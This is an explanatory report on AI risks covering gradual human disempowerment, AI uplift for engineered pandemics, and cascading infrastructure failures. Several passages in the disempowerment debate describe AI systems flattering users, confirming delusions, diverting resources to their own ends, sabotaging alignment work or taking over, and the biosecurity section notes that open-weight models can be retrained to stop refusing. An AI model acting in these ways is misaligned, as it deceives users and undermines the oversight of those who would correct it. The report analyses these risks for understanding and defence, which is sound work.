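Money can also buy influence over politics and culture. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades shaping public attitudes and government policy. Companies that profit from replacing workers have reason to lobby against rules that would slow them down, and success makes them richer and better able to lobby. Countries face similar pressure, because one that holds AI back to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind one that does not. The most powerful economies might then be those whose citizens have the least influence.

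This account explains how each loss of influence could make the others worse, but does not estimate by how much. The same connections could also help people keep their influence. Voters who still control the government can tax companies, and customers who still have money can reject products that harm them. Whether people keep losing influence depends on how much they have left when the pressure becomes serious, which the paper does not determine.

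### What the evidence shows so far

No country has stopped needing its people, so researchers can only look for early signs, such as a fall in the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. The long stability of the US labour share supports the claim that economies have depended on human work, but it also means that a century of electrification and computing did not noticeably reduce that dependence.

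There are some signs of change among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 update of Stanford research on AI and jobs, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. AI is one possible reason, but companies that overhired during a boom or face higher borrowing costs may also stop recruiting before they dismiss experienced staff. If those companies are concentrated in industries that use AI widely, young people in exposed jobs would fall behind even without AI replacing anyone.

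If AI did cause the gap, that would fit the prediction that employers will stop training people for work they expect to automate, but it would be weak evidence that people are losing influence. Young workers in a few occupations could lose ground while labour as a whole kept its share of income. The update, as its title indicates, did not find displacement across the economy.

The evidence on persuasion is more direct. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people for the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a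 neutral topic did. AI beat the debaters by another 4.6 points. In a later experiment, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

AI also persuaded people to donate more than professional fundraisers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

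Most of AI's persuasive advantage seems to have come from how much information it could produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which were which.

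When the researchers contacted participants from the opinion experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation therefore does little lasting damage to anyone's independence, though the experiments did not test the effect of years of daily conversations. The participants had also agreed to a chat with a median length of 14 minutes, which few voters would do for a campaign.

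These experiments support the gradual argument in one respect, because a campaign that used to need hundreds of willing canvassers may soon need none, and the canvassers would then lose the chance to refuse. They don't show culture drifting towards conclusions that nobody wanted, because people chose every position the AI argued for. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could flow to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that decide what their models will argue, and either would be a form of power concentration.

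*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's model Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers counted a conversation as disempowering if it left someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. Transcripts rarely show what a person values or does afterwards, so the study mostly measured the potential for these harms. Claude models rated the conversations. On a sample that people had also rated, more than 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one severity level of the human ratings.

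Serious cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or invent information, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases among them. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development, which made up some 40 percent of use. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Actions of this kind appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations, which is probably an undercount, because people who regret taking advice may not go back to say so.

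In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend is uncertain because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed over that time. More worryingly, users rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favorably than average. Companies that rely on user approval to train or sell AI would therefore have a commercial reason to provide more of them, even without intending to weaken anyone.

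The study measures something quite different from the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Its definition counts people as empowered if they see the world accurately and act on their own values, even if nothing they do makes any difference. A whole society could meet that definition after losing control of its economy and government. Sharma and colleagues propose a link between the two. Workers who let AI speak for them might outcompete those who don't, and less and less of the economy's output would then reflect human values. They did not test this, and the low rates in software work give it little support so far.

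### Would the owners lose control too?

Davidson, who worked on Forethought's study of coups, questions whether gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that culture becomes more dangerous once societies no longer need human labour. But he thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in charge.

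His main argument is that even if people stop earning wages, they will still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn nothing, the 940 units of income that don't go to workers in the example above all go to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among easily copied systems could push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could tax whatever was left. Owners could tell their own AI systems to invest for them, much as rich people now use fund managers. Owners would also have the money to decide which cultural products succeeded.

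Davidson expects wealth and power to become very concentrated because most people own little, but he doubts that the owners and leaders would lose out as well. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If they had AI advisers that told the truth, they would be warned before they lost control, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. He also objects to counting every decision that people hand to AI as a loss. An AI that shared people's goals and understood the world better could give them more of what they care about, and he compares insisting on human decisions to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions.

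This scenario also requires AI that is misaligned enough to neglect people's interests but not enough to seek power. Davidson thinks this middle state might not last, because millions of AI systems could work on fixing the misalignment for years. They would probably either succeed or turn out to be sabotaging the work, in which case the danger would be the more familiar one of an AI takeover.

Davidson then tried to write the best opposing case. In it, about 20 AI companies compete across several rival blocs. People come to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects, and they prefer assistants that flatter them to ones that tell them the truth. To stay competitive, everyone has to use AI that gives them a small benefit and diverts more than 99 percent of the resources to its own ends. Nobody dies, so leaders have little selfish reason to stop it. Davidson found the scenario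 more convincing than he had expected, but still much less likely than a human power grab or a takeover by power-seeking AI.

Jan Kulveit answered that the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts tolerably well, he thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen. If it means that AI carries out what humanity would want after full reflection, he agrees that it could not. Davidson disagreed about the weaker definition, saying that if AI met it, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

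Kulveit argued that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so people living on investments would depend heavily on the state. Davidson asked how this differed from today, when property already depends entirely on the state. One participant answered well on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. They added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But as another participant noted, most AI systems would face the same restriction, so the restriction mainly helps well-connected humans.

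On culture, Kulveit replied that Davidson treats people's wants as fixed, when culture does much to form them. As an example, he said that anonymous X accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that AI systems, unlike those account holders, would have owners who could control their output. That is less reassuring if the owners are shareholders in rival companies that all make money from clickbait. Each company could do what its owners asked and still help to create a culture that none of those owners would have chosen.

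Kulveit also doubted that a few dozen people control large states and companies, because the person at the top often serves the institution more than they control it. If a government's AI systems served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship. If they served the institution as a whole, officials might end up approving decisions that none of them could change. Davidson asked why officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not protect its citizens, as the state is supposed to do.

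One of the co-authors described a scenario that does not require misaligned AI. A leader might accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then gains full control of everything they own. Anyone who refused such deals could fall behind people who took them. This answers Davidson's question about why informed leaders would give up control, because the benefit comes long before the loss. But it assumes that AI offering better terms would be unavailable or less competitive, and Davidson has reason to doubt that if researchers have solved alignment.

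Both sides predict that people who own little will lose their income from work and most of their political leverage. They disagree mainly about whether any humans keep control. Davidson has the better case while a few owners can still understand and redirect their AI systems. Kulveit's case gets stronger as ownership spreads across many competing institutions, because then nobody can change course alone.

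### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit pointed to the British monarchy to show that people can hold formal power without real power. Officials still do many things in the king's name. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the crown from about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in what the customs were and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no say in either. Similarly, AI-run institutions might keep collecting income in the name of human owners who had no control over it.

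A reader of the essay objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II also defied it, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted tighter limits. American colonists won their independence in a war, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up the rest of their power peacefully because they had seen what happened to rulers who resisted. According to this objection, the true parallel would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the others surrendering, which is an ordinary AI takeover.

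The objection seriously weakens the analogy as a picture of gradual change. Kulveit is still right that a title can outlive the power behind it, but this history suggests that rulers fight to keep real power and usually give it up only when someone threatens them.

The same reader suggested a more peaceful cause that fits the argument better. Most of the best writers were commoners, aristocrats read them, and some aristocrats came to believe that the people deserved more power. AI writers might persuade humans to hand over control in the same way. But the French court put up with Voltaire partly because no flatterer was as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, people who want to keep human control could produce equally entertaining material with much less money than the other side.

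Another reader argued that medieval kings had been useful to their nobles because a royal court could settle disputes without a war. When kings began to take the absolute power they had long claimed, the old reason for having a king disappeared. This version is closest to the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, since a king's position depended on being useful to people who could remove him.

### Would people resist?

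The bloodshed in the history of monarchy raises the broader question of whether people would accept losing their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual decline leave out resistance, and criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks. Both describe feedback that makes matters worse, such as lost wages leading to lost political power, but say little about the opposite feedback, in which people who are losing out organise and slow the process down.

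Workers have often resisted automation. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Film and television writers who went on strike in 2023 demanded limits on the use of AI. Other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Public anger over redundancies depends less on whether AI caused them than on whether people blame it. The gap in young people's employment could therefore have political effects even if economists eventually traced it to something else.

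Jedlička expects some people to defend AI against those who have lost work or independence. These defenders might include workers whose jobs depend on the AI industry and people who have grown attached to AI companions. The balance between the two sides would differ from country to country. Jedlička doubts that a single process would disempower everyone everywhere, because the European Union has a tradition of strong worker protection and the Chinese government keeps tight control over its economy. One partial answer is Kulveit and colleagues' point that countries that hold back may lose out to those that don't.

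Jedlička also thinks people may react to advanced AI before it arrives. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations about advanced AI change society enough to redirect AI development. A widely believed warning about disempowerment could then help prevent it.

He slightly overstates what is missing. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and they argue that automated security forces could make protest useless. But that answer applies late in the process, when machines already do the policing. They say much less about the earlier years, when strikes and elections would still work.

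Strikes hurt employers who need the strikers, so people have the most power to resist while AI can do only part of their work. That is also when the danger is hardest to see, especially if wages are rising. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. By then, protesters might no longer be able to stop anything by refusing to work.

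## How much does AI add to the risk of an engineered pandemic?

A small group, or perhaps one person, could start a pandemic, whereas a coup needs at least enough soldiers or machines to hold a capital. A contagious pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) spreads on its own after release, so the attacker would not need supporters or control of anything afterwards. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, and almost none of them would know how. AI adds to the risk if it increases the number who want to or the share of them who know how.

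### What an attacker would have to manage

An attacker would have to want to cause mass death, know what to do, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and release the pathogen in a way that started an epidemic. Failure at any stage would end the attempt. Someone who had the motive and a 50% chance of completing each of the other four stages would succeed about one time in 16, and an untrained person's chances would be far lower.

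AI could help an attacker most by providing knowledge. A language model can explain published research and answer follow-up questions. It could also help with laboratory work by suggesting why an experiment failed. It can help less with getting materials, which someone still has to buy from a supplier, or with releasing the pathogen, which is a physical act. AI is unlikely to make many people want to kill at random, but someone who already wants to may be more likely to try if a chatbot makes the task look possible.

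How much this help matters depends on where people usually fail. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that they fail at the laboratory work. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been published for decades, but biologists learn to carry them out by working beside someone experienced and failing repeatedly. Even moving a small amount of liquid between containers depends on the liquid's thickness, the room's temperature and the speed of the hand, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. People who study expertise call this unwritten skill tacit knowledge. If it is the main barrier, a machine that only supplies text will not remove it.

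### Why such attacks have been rare

People tried to use disease as a weapon long before they understood it. In 1763 British personnel at Fort Pitt tried to infect Indigenous people with items from a hospital, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts. It is still unclear whether this caused the outbreaks that followed.

Twentieth-century states had the scientists and factories to do much more. But a government has a strong reason not to use a contagious weapon, because the epidemic could spread across the border and kill its own people. A state programme can still kill people by accident. In 1979 a release from a Soviet military plant killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. If AI speeds up military or other high-risk research, it could make both accidents and attacks more likely.

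Some terrorists have had the motive without the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread disease in the early 1990s caused no known deaths, and it later killed people with a chemical weapon. The person who posted contaminated letters in the United States in 2001 was more capable. The FBI concluded that he was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, but the suspect died before trial. According to Hindustan Times, the letters infected 22 people and killed five. It also reported that 32,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution and that cleaning the postal buildings cost over $200 million. The disease did not spread from person to person, so it could not have caused a pandemic.

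There have been too few cases to estimate how often such attacks will happen, but they suggest that few people or groups have both the motive and the skill to carry one out. AI could make that combination more common.

### More attackers, or worse attacks

This kind of help, called uplift, could let more people cause a known kind of harm or let experts cause a worse one.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would like to cause a pandemic, one in 100,000 could do it, and the two traits are unrelated. Among 8 billion people, 8,000 would have the motive, and there would be about an 8 percent chance that any of them also had the skill. If AI raised the share who could do it to one in 1,000, about eight people would have both the motive and the skill, with no change in the disease itself.

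AI that helps experts might hardly increase the number of people able to engineer a pandemic, but it could let each of them do more damage. For existential risk, the greater damage probably matters more than the number of capable people, because past pandemics left most people alive and a disease that threatened everyone would have to be far worse.

Language models are most likely to increase the number of attackers, since they let an untrained person ask questions in ordinary words. Biological design tools, which are AI models that learn from genetic sequences or molecular structures and produce new sequences, are more likely to help experts. In August 2026 researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute published 16 working viral genomes that such models had designed. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the work could lead to new treatments. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets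 DNA* notes that a fairly small model can do this kind of design if it has detailed biological data, so restricting access to large computers would not be enough to control the tools.

In February 2026, more than 100 researchers proposed in *Science* that governments restrict a narrow band of sensitive pathogen data, much as they restrict access to health records. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports that some developers had already chosen to leave data about viruses out of their training, but other people can add the data back if it is freely available online. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, conceded that no expert-backed framework yet identifies which data are dangerous. She also said that the proposal was not aimed at ordinary chatbots.

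The two kinds of AI may soon be used together. Language models can now operate other software, so one might run a design tool for someone who could not use it alone. That person would still have to turn the design into a living organism, and would have no easy way to tell a good design from a useless one.

### What tests on a computer show

The best-known measure of AI's practical knowledge of virology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio released in 2025. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes 322 difficult questions, many with an image, about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio gave parts of the test to about three dozen leading virologists, who scored 22 percent on average. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, did better than 94 percent of them on questions in their own specialities. By May 2026 the latest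 models were scoring between 55 and 61 percent.

The experts' score understates their knowledge because each question has 4 to 10 statements, and a person must identify every correct one to get it right. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 74 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get only 22 percent of questions right. At 90 percent per statement, the score would be 59 percent. The best models are clearly ahead, but the gap in knowledge is smaller than the gap in scores.

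The test also leaves out openly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. The experts taking the test could use the internet, but they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no colleagues to help, whereas a virologist at a bench can ask a colleague or look at the cells again.

A model's score does not show what an untrained person could achieve with the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices problems from eight question sets, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Some used several language models and the internet, while others used only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had also attempted four of the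 sets, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

The multiplier is large partly because the novices without AI did badly. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives accuracy of about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. Those rounded figures suggest a ratio nearer 3.4, and most of the assisted answers were still wrong. On the virology test, assisted novices scored 28 percent, far below what the best models scored alone. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere and concluded that people were not using the models as well as they could. Users might do much better if they learned to tell good answers from bad ones, though that is hard for someone who does not know the subject.

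### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most realistic public evidence. Researchers at the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones.

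The tasks used a harmless laboratory virus to simulate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Success meant completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Nearly everyone had expected AI to help more, as the success rates for the three core tasks show:

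| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. They estimated an 86 percent probability that AI helped at all.

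The trial gives some support to the argument about tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI also became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult without a mentor.

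### What the result can and cannot rule out

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices using mid-2025 models. If AI had made an ordinary student five times as likely to succeed at these tasks, the researchers would probably have seen it. METR, which tests advanced AI and helped run the trial, reported that several people lowered their estimates of the present risk because of the result.

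The trial cannot rule out a moderate effect. Because so few people completed all three tasks, it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. With two more successes, the group with AI would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8 percent.

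A real attacker's task would also be harder in some ways and easier in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and practised separate tasks without joining them into one project. But they had only eight weeks, could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and had no reason to persist beyond their pay and a bonus. The models' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were switched off, so they cannot explain the poor results.

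Many participants also used the AI badly. METR (2026) notes that 40 percent never uploaded a photograph of their work, and suggests that people may have been slow to learn what the models could do. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at growing cells, so using the AI more, without using it more skillfully, might not have helped.

A later analysis for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND suggests that bad advice was also to blame. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks, looking at a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded at the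 task, which is 21 percent of 56 but 41 percent of 29, so the hands-on work may have been a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. However, some of those with a bad plan might have failed at the bench anyway.

Better models can avoid giving bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several mistakes that earlier models had made, and coped better with badly written questions. They think a new trial might find more uplift. Nobody appears to have published one using 2026 models, so the best laboratory evidence comes from models more than a year out of date.

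The newer evidence comes from testing models without novices. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real points at which a laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The agents interpreted earlier results well, but the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41 percent of the criteria for a good choice. A one-sentence hint often showed that an agent had the knowledge it needed. An experienced biologist could supply such hints but a novice usually could not, which is a reason to expect AI to help experts more than novices. The test came from a company, Gamow Labs, and each agent attempted each task only once.

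Automation might eventually make up for an attacker's lack of laboratory skill. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making a common test protein from $698 to $422 a gram. Hindustan Times reports that people still had to keep the laboratory running. An attacker would also need access to a laboratory like this, and its operators could check what a customer was making.

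Nobody has run a comparable laboratory trial with experts. METR considers such trials essential but much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and it is unclear how to score a plan for something new. Anthropic has tested experts only on planning, the stage at which AI helps most. In a 2026 trial of 33 people, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. That is a substantial gain, but the assessors judged that even the best plans were not fully workable.

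### What the developers have concluded

OpenAI has treated its most capable models as "High" in biological risk since July 2025. In its framework, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The next level, Critical, covers a model that could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process using laboratory equipment without human involvement. OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

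Anthropic similarly distinguishes CB-1, which concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns new ones. In September 2026 it judged that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

These judgements are consistent with the laboratory trial. A company applies a precautionary level when it can no longer show that its model is safe, which takes much less evidence than showing in a trial that a model is dangerous. The companies were also judging newer models than the trial used. For years they could cite their models' poor scores on biology tests as reassurance, but the models now beat experts on those tests.

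The companies assess their own models, and a higher rating commits them to expensive safeguards, so they have a commercial reason to rate the models low. Their decision to treat the lower threshold as reached is therefore more credible than their assurance that they have not crossed the higher one. Outside evidence is also scarcest for the higher threshold, because crossing it depends on what experts can do with AI in a laboratory.

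### Which defences block which stage?

Safeguards on AI models are meant to block the knowledge stage. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and use classifiers to catch requests that get through. These safeguards did not seem to obstruct participants in the computer-based study much, since 89.6 percent told Zhang and colleagues that they had little difficulty getting sensitive information. Developers have since strengthened their safeguards, but anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and retrain it to stop refusing. Stricter safeguards also hinder legitimate biologists, whose questions can look much like an attacker's.

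METR argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop. It also thinks companies can accept somewhat more risk when they can still restrict a model after release, which is impossible once people have downloaded it.

Screening DNA orders blocks the materials stage. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check both the customer and the sequence. The usual check compares an order with known dangerous sequences. In October 2025 researchers reported in Science that AI could redesign some proteins so that screening software no longer flagged their sequences. They tested this only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. According to Hindustan Times, the screening companies sent out fixes before the paper appeared.

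A check for what a sequence does would be harder to fool than a check for what it resembles. The US government's screening standard was due to switch to checking function on 13 October 2026, but eleven days earlier Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that officials had not issued the guidance companies needed to follow it. By November the government had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would legally require screening of orders and customers. Even under a national law, attackers could still look for a supplier abroad that does not screen.

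A major advantage of screening over model safeguards is that it works whether the attacker learned what to order from AI, a textbook or a doctorate. It would therefore still give some protection if all model safeguards failed.

RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) recommends combining several defences because any one of them can fail. In it, the biologist Steph Guerra argues for defences that reduce misuse without stopping useful research. If three independent defences each stopped 80 percent of attempts, fewer than 1 percent would get past all three. Real defences are not fully independent, since an attacker skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next. Layered defences probably work best against novices, who are also the most likely to need help from AI.

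The remaining defences work after a pathogen has been released. Early detection gives people more time to respond. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in samples from patients or sewage. If infections double every five days, noticing an outbreak 20 days earlier means responding when there are one-sixteenth as many cases. AI may also help with detection. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-designed pathogens without an internet connection.

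Good respirators and filtered air can block transmission of many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect three people, protection has to prevent more than two-thirds of infections. People who keep food, water and electricity running would need protective equipment first, because they cannot stay at home.

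Scientists usually have to identify a pathogen before they can make a vaccine against it. The first COVID-19 vaccines won approval almost 11 months after researchers published the virus's genetic sequence, which was very fast by earlier standards. AI could shorten the design work, which is one aim of Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, along with preventing misuse. Hindustan Times reports that the government is providing £100 million for the lab, with up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Trials, manufacturing and delivery would still take time, so people would have to rely on stockpiled equipment until the vaccines arrived.

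## Could AI bring down the infrastructure that people depend on?

A power cut becomes dangerous if it lasts long enough to cut off the water, phones and fuel that people need to live and engineers need to repair the grid. AI could contribute to such a collapse in three ways. People could use it to attack the computers that run power stations and waterworks. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, could break into or disable these systems without being told to. Or many operators could come to rely on the same AI model or software, so that one fault stops them all.

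Few people have reason to want a lasting collapse. A criminal who demands a ransom needs a victim who can still pay, and a government that wrecked a rival's grid would risk retaliation. But governments do prepare for war. Hammer, in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, cites an American warning from February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside US infrastructure networks for at least five years, ready to disrupt them in a crisis. Deterrence might stop a government from using that access, but it would not prevent an accident such as a faulty update, which needs no motive.

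### How one loss leads to others

Suppose a whole country loses electricity. Electric trains, traffic lights and card terminals stop at once. Mobile phone masts typically have batteries that last a few hours. Tanks on high ground keep supplying water, but they run dry because the pumps that refill them have stopped. Filling stations have fuel underground but cannot pump it out. Hospitals switch to diesel generators and soon need more fuel, but the delivery drivers are struggling to refuel their own trucks.

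A blackout can become harder to end the longer it lasts, because after a few days repair crews face the same shortages as everyone else. They need fuel to reach a substation and a working phone to agree with the control room on which line to switch on, but the phone network needs the electricity they are trying to restore.

Engineers cannot restart a dead grid all at once, because most large power stations need outside electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls. A few stations, often hydroelectric, can start without it, which engineers call a black start. Operators use one of these to start a larger station, then reconnect customers in small groups, because too much demand at once would shut the new network down. They may restore several separate sections of the grid, called islands, and must synchronize their alternating currents before joining them.

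Restoring power takes hours or days if the equipment still works, but replacing the equipment could take years. The large transformers that link long-distance power lines to local networks can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build them to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for one at 80 to 210 weeks in 2024. Utilities keep some spares and can route power around a few broken units. But if hundreds failed in many countries, utilities would compete for the output of a small number of factories, which also need electricity. No known cyberattack has come close to causing damage on that scale.

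### What past failures show

Four well-documented failures show how different causes play out:

| Event | Cause | Reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Hackers attacked three power companies | About 225,000 customers | 3 to 6 hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Hackers used malware built for power grids | About a fifth of the city's night-time electricity use | About 75 minutes |
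| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A security company sent out a faulty update | About 8.5 million computers worldwide | Mostly within a week |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Several weaknesses in voltage control combined | More than 50 million people | Up to 16 hours |

The US government blames Russian state hackers for the 2015 attack on three Ukrainian power companies, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The hackers struck the companies within half an hour of each other. The companies' control software was still infected when they restored power, so staff went to the substations and closed the switches by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, praised them but warned that utilities which rely more on automation might be unable to do the same.

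A year later, hackers cut off 200 megawatts of power in and around Kyiv, and workers again switched to manual control (SecurityWeek, *Ukraine Power Outage Possibly Caused by Cyberattack*). The security analyst Sergio Caltagirone estimated in Dark Reading's *First Malware Designed Solely for Electric Grids Caused 2016 Ukraine Outage* that the same malware could cause an outage of up to two days in the United States, where substations are more automated.

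The CrowdStrike failure spread much further without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had installed it crashed every time they started, so they could not download a correction and staff had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft estimated the fault hit fewer than 1 percent of Windows machines, but these included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. On 25 July, CrowdStrike said more than 97 percent of affected systems were working again.

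This was a common-mode failure, and a calculation shows why such failures matter. Suppose ten power companies each have a 1 percent chance of a serious outage in a given week, from unrelated causes. The chance that all ten fail in the same week is 1 in 100 billion billion. Now suppose they all use the same control program, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance each week of a fault that stops it everywhere. The chance of losing all ten is now at least 1 in 10,000, even though the program is far more reliable than any of the companies.

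The Iberian blackout shows how a failure can spread through a grid faster than anyone can react. That morning, the operators' calculations had shown the grid could survive the loss of any one major component, according to Digital Substation. Then voltage began to rise in Spain. Power plants disconnected to protect themselves, and because they had been helping to hold the voltage down, each disconnection pushed it higher and forced more plants off. The grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Automatic emergency systems worked as designed, but engineers had built them mainly to handle a shortage of power, not a surge in voltage.

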